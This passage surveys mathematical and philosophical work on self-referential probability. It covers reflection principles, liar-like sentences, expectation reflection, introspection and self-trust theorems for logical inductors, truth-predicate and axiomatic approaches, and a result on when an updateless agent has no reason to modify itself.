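The indirect route through reflective oracles has the same problem. Suppose T proves that some hypothesis about an oracle implies that Pr is coherent (C) and obeys the inner principle (I). The hypothesis cannot be more probable than C and I together, so P must give it probability 0 as well.

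One could avoid conditioning by starting with the assignment built from M, which already gives C and I probability 1. But an agent using it would have a guarantee about P* instead of the guarantee it needed about the probabilities it was using. The post concludes that the plan cannot work as intended, but leaves open whether a weaker inner principle could replace I.

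## Weaker principles considered since 2015

The first candidate for a weaker inner principle came up in the comments on the 2015 post, which proposes none itself.

### Allowing an error

A commenter was looking for a way to stop probabilistic agents from procrastinating over pressing a button. The suggestion was to add a margin of error ε, say 0.01, to the inner principle:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε") = 1.

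Because of the margin, neither of the earlier arguments against I works against the new principle. H is equivalent to "Pr(H) < 1", but the new principle makes it certain only that Pr(H) < 1.01, which does not imply H. If we rebuild K with the new principle in place of I, it is certain that Pr(K) < 0.015, which is compatible with Pr(K) = 0.005.

A reply in the thread proved that P gives probability 1 to each individual instance if we also replace "= 1" with "> 1 − ε". Let B be the sentence "a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε", and suppose that some instance has probability below 1. Then there is a positive probability that a < Pr(φ) < b and Pr(B) ≤ 1 − ε both hold. By the contrapositive of outer reflection, a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, so P(φ) lies strictly inside the wider interval, and outer reflection gives P(B) = 1. Since 1 > 1 − ε, applying outer reflection again gives probability 1 to "Pr(B) > 1 − ε". This contradicts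 the positive probability of Pr(B) ≤ 1 − ε.

The proof needs both changes. Without the wider interval, P(φ) could equal an endpoint, as P(G) = 0.3 does for the interval from 0 to 0.3, and B need not be certain. Without the change to "> 1 − ε", the last step would fail, because outer reflection guarantees that Pr(B) is above every threshold below 1, but not that it is exactly 1.

Conditioning requires a single sentence that covers every φ, a and b, and the individual instances do not imply that sentence. Like the consistency of T, the general statement could fail in a nonstandard model where every standard instance holds. Any exception would involve a nonstandard number that codes either a "sentence" or an endpoint, and outer reflection does not constrain such cases.

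The person who gave the proof remembered that Christiano had an argument against the general version for small enough ε, but not the argument itself. Another comment sketched the idea, which is to build a liar sentence from a Lipschitz function with no approximate fixed point. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. An approximate fixed point is an input that the function maps to nearly the same value.

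This is presumably possible because there are infinitely many sentences. A continuous function that turns a finite list of probabilities into another list of the same length always has a fixed point, and Pr can assign the probabilities at that point to a finite group of liar sentences, as it assigns 0.3 to G. For infinite lists, some Lipschitz functions move every list by at least a fixed distance, where the distance between two lists is the largest difference between corresponding entries. If sentences depended on Pr through such a function, Pr would have an error above ε on at least one of them.

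No one in the thread wrote out the argument in full. The person who sketched it wanted someone to check it for loopholes, and suspected that it ruled out only a slightly stronger principle. Someone then asked whether ε could depend on φ. The reply was that this might work if ε were small enough at the paradoxical sentence, but that there was no apparent good rule for choosing it. The discussion therefore contains neither a proof nor a refutation of the general ε-version.

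### Expectation reflection

Christiano also asked about a principle that constrains only averages. Let X be a quantity that T proves to be a single real number within fixed bounds. Its expectation E(X) is its average value over the models, weighted by μ. If X is 1 when φ is true and 0 when φ is false, then E(X) is just P(φ). Let Ex be the symbol inside the language that stands for E, as Pr stands for P. Expectation reflection requires that, for every such X,

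E(Ex(X)) = E(X).

For the version of G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.5", suppose that Pr(G) is 0.4 in half the models, by weight, and 0.6 in the rest. G is true in the first half and false in the second, so P(G) = 0.5. The average of Pr(G) is also 0.5, so expectation reflection holds for G. Outer reflection fails, because it would require "0.45 < Pr(G) < 0.55" to be certain, while Pr(G) differs from P(G) by 0.1 in every model. This example checks only G and does not show that we can treat all other sentences the same way.

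The principle still excludes some values of P(G). If P(G) were 0.2, then Pr(G) would be at least 0.5 in 80% of the models. As long as Pr takes no negative values, the average of Pr(G) would be at least 0.4, which is too high.

Christiano asked whether an assignment could satisfy expectation reflection and also be certain that it does. A later forum post proves that one can. Let R be the sentence "for every X on which Ex is defined, Ex(Ex(X)) = Ex(X)". Over a suitable extension of set theory, there is an expectation E that satisfies expectation reflection and gives R probability 1. By the same argument, E can also be certain that Ex is a genuine expectation, which is the counterpart of C. So E can be certain of two statements much like C and I, whereas the 2015 theorem implies that P(C and I) = 0.

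The proof uses Kakutani's theorem again, this time on the space of expectations. For each expectation F, it considers the expectations E that meet two conditions:

- E expects Ex to behave like F, so E(Ex(X)) = F(X) for every X.
- E gives R a probability of at least 1 − d, where d is the distance from F to the nearest expectation that satisfies expectation reflection.

At a fixed point, E and F are the same. Then E satisfies expectation reflection by the first condition, so d is 0, and R has probability 1 by the second.

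The difficult step is to show that every F has such an E. Let F* be the nearest expectation that satisfies the principle. The proof puts weight 1 − d on models in which Ex is F* and R is true, and weight d on models in which Ex lies on the other side of F, just far enough away to bring the average back to F. Suppose d is 0.1, F*(X) is 0.5 and F(X) is 0.52. In the second group of models Ex(X) must be 0.7, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. If F(X) were 0.58, Ex(X) would have to be 1.3, which is impossible for a probability. The post's base theory therefore allows Ex to take values well outside the proper bounds. This balancing is impossible under outer reflection, because Pr has to be close to the same P in almost every model.

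The post's author said nobody had yet vetted the proof, and that Sam Eisenstat had found a significant gap in an earlier version. The author also did not know exactly which quantities the result covers. T may be unable to prove any bounds for a quantity that depends on every value of Ex at once and behaves wildly when Ex is not a genuine expectation.

Even if the proof is correct, being right on average is a limited kind of self-knowledge. An agent that only adds up expected payoffs loses nothing when its errors balance. But an agent that acts when a probability exceeds 0.55 needs to know whether it does, and in the example with G the answer is wrong in half the models.

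### Probabilities that change from day to day

A logical inductor, the process that revises its probabilities each day, represents its own probabilities differently. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n, and let Prₙ be the expression in the language that denotes them. The inductor is a program, so Prₙ can be defined in arithmetic, whereas Pr is a new symbol open to interpretation. T can prove what the inductor's probabilities for day n are once the program has run.

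*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a sentence's probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices against which no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Traders could profit from predictable mistakes the inductor made about its own prices, so it has to learn to avoid them.

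Their introspection theorem concerns an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, one for each day, with bounds aₙ and bₙ. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Prₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Prₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

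The theorem guarantees nothing when Pₙ(φₙ) is within δₙ of a bound, and the probabilities of the paradoxical sentences end up that close. In a daily version of H, Hₙ is equivalent to "Prₙ(Hₙ) < 1". The contradiction for P came from a step to exact certainty, which the theorem does not require on any day. If Pₙ(Hₙ) is 0.99, introspection requires "Prₙ(Hₙ) < 1" to have a probability above 1 − εₙ, and 0.99 is high enough as long as εₙ is above 0.01. As n increases, Pₙ(Hₙ) can move closer to 1 without reaching it. The inductor can also become certain of Hₙ after day n, since it can then compute Pₙ(Hₙ), and its later probabilities do not change that number.

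Garrabrant and colleagues also prove an approximate form of expectation reflection, in which the gap between Pₙ(φₙ) and the inductor's expectation of Prₙ(φₙ) shrinks to 0. Another theorem extends this to later days, so that the inductor's current probability approaches its expectation of its future probability.

The self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p. The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 just past p. This is necessary because of sentences such as "my probability for this sentence on that later day will be below 0.5". The inductor gives this sentence a probability near 0 conditional on the later probability being exactly 0.5, since the sentence is then false, but about 0.5 conditional only on the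 later probability being extremely close to 0.5.

These theorems describe the inductor from outside, as outer reflection describes P, so they don't settle what probability the inductor gives to the general statement. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that every sentence T does not refute has positive probability in the limit. If T proves only truths about arithmetic, it cannot refute the introspection theorem, which is true and expressible in arithmetic. The general statement of the inductor's own introspection therefore has positive limiting probability. Conditioning on a sentence consistent with T produces another logical inductor, so the step that the 2015 theorem blocks for P is possible here with a weaker principle, although the sentence still describes the old inductor and not the new one.

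P can assign probability 1 to the consistency of T, but an inductor's limiting probability for that statement is strictly between 0 and 1. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof in T of length at most f(n) reaches a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases. The inductor's guarantees also take effect slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on the rate of convergence and call their account impractical.

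### Truth predicates and axioms

Philosophers working on the same paradoxes have tried changing how we state introspection. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, takes the earlier rule that an agent is certain of its own probabilities, which conflicted with G, and rewrites it with a truth predicate:

if "φ has probability at least r" is true, then it has probability 1.

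The change affects only paradoxical sentences, because truth here follows a construction by Saul Kripke in which some sentences never receive a truth value. The construction begins with a set of possible worlds, each with its own probability measure over the worlds. It first evaluates the sentences that mention neither truth nor probability, then the sentences about those, and so on until nothing changes.

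Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and the construction has so far made ψ true in one and false in another, leaving it undetermined in the third. The probability of ψ is then between 1/3 and 2/3. "ψ has probability at least 0.3" becomes true and "ψ has probability at least 0.7" becomes false, but "ψ has probability at least 0.5" stays undetermined until ψ is settled in the third world. A liar sentence is never settled. The statements about probability that would cause trouble are therefore never true, so the rewritten rule does not apply to them. Campbell-Moore proves that this rule and the matching one for negated statements both hold in every such structure where each world's measure assigns probability 1 to the set of worlds with that same measure.

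The approach gives up coherence. It assigns a liar sentence λ the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of a single probability, and it gives even the logical truth "λ or not λ" a lower bound of 0. However, it can keep to the standard whole numbers, whereas the 2013 assignment cannot, as Campbell-Moore shows with H. If H is true, Pr(H) is below 1, so some whole number n satisfies Pr(H) ≤ 1 − 1/n. P gives probability 1 to the existence of such an n but probability 0 to each particular n. In her semantics, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities that one of 0, 1, …, n has it, provided that the measures over worlds satisfy the corresponding limit condition.

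*Axioms for typefree subjective probability*, by Cezary Cieśliński, Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb, keeps classical logic and single-valued probabilities, and investigates which principles we can add to a minimal set of axioms. Any principle we add as an axiom has probability 1, as does everything it implies, because the system proves that each of its theorems has probability 1.

The earlier λ argument ruled out the axiom that if φ is certain, then it is certain that φ is certain. The paper finds that two related axioms are inconsistent as well:

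- if φ is not certain, then it is certain that φ is not certain;
- if it is certain that φ is not certain, then φ is not certain.

One of these weaker principles is consistent: if it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain. The proof uses a model in which every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

The minimal axioms also conflict with a principle that Bas van Fraassen considered uncontroversial. It says that φ has probability a conditional on "Pr(φ) = a", provided that condition has positive probability. The sentence H is equivalent to the negation of "Pr(H) = 1". If "Pr(H) = 1" had positive probability, the principle would give H probability 1 conditional on it, but H is false under that condition. So "Pr(H) = 1" has probability 0, and H has probability 1. "Pr(H) = 1" is therefore a theorem, so it has probability 1 too, which is a contradiction.

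No consistent system S that includes the minimal axioms can prove that everything S proves has probability 1. Part of C resembles this statement, but P can still give C probability 1, because doing so does not make C an axiom.

Van Fraassen's better-known principle concerns probabilities at different times. Philosophers still dispute a version that says a coherent agent's current probabilities must match its estimates of its future ones. Defenders argue that an agent who violates it will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Critics reply that this argument assumes agents are certain of their own probabilities. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace the disagreement to whether we know that agents without this certainty reliably act on their probabilities.

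### Trust in one's own decisions

Recent work on self-trust has returned to agents that can rewrite themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to modify its future behaviour. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which evaluates actions using the probabilities the agent had before making any observations.

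An agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the value of a plan depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation decides everything and no part of the agent has to trust another.

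Their main theorem is about an agent that decides separately after each observation. Suppose it considers a modification that would force a particular response to one other observation. The proof compares this modification with ordinary actions:

1. The modification is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside, given that the agent would make the forced response anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response to the other observation.
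3. The agent expects the response chosen by its own decision procedure to be at least as good as the response in that best combination.
4. The agent is certain that it will follow this procedure, so some ordinary action is worth at least as much as the modification.

The agent can trust its choice of response without knowing what it will be, a kind of trust that the Löb obstacle prevents in agents that rely on proofs. But the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It covers only modifications that change a single response, and it assumes that the agent's separate choices do not interfere with one another. Demski and colleagues compare the third step to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

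The certainty in the fourth step is a belief about the agent's own expectations, since the decision procedure picks the action with the highest expected utility. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on such nested expectations, and suggest that handling them with Christiano's framework would improve the proof. They add that the result would still be unrealistic, because no one can compute the required probabilities.

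Exact ties would also be a problem there. If two actions have the same expected utility under P, outer reflection allows either one to have infinitesimally higher expected utility under Pr, and which one does may vary between models. An agent that broke the tie in favour of one action could then not be certain that its choice had the highest expected utility under Pr.

Demski and colleagues would prefer to build on logical induction, but it does not yet support a suitable version of their decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on how an inductor treats sentences it has not yet assigned probabilities to would allow a more realistic theorem.
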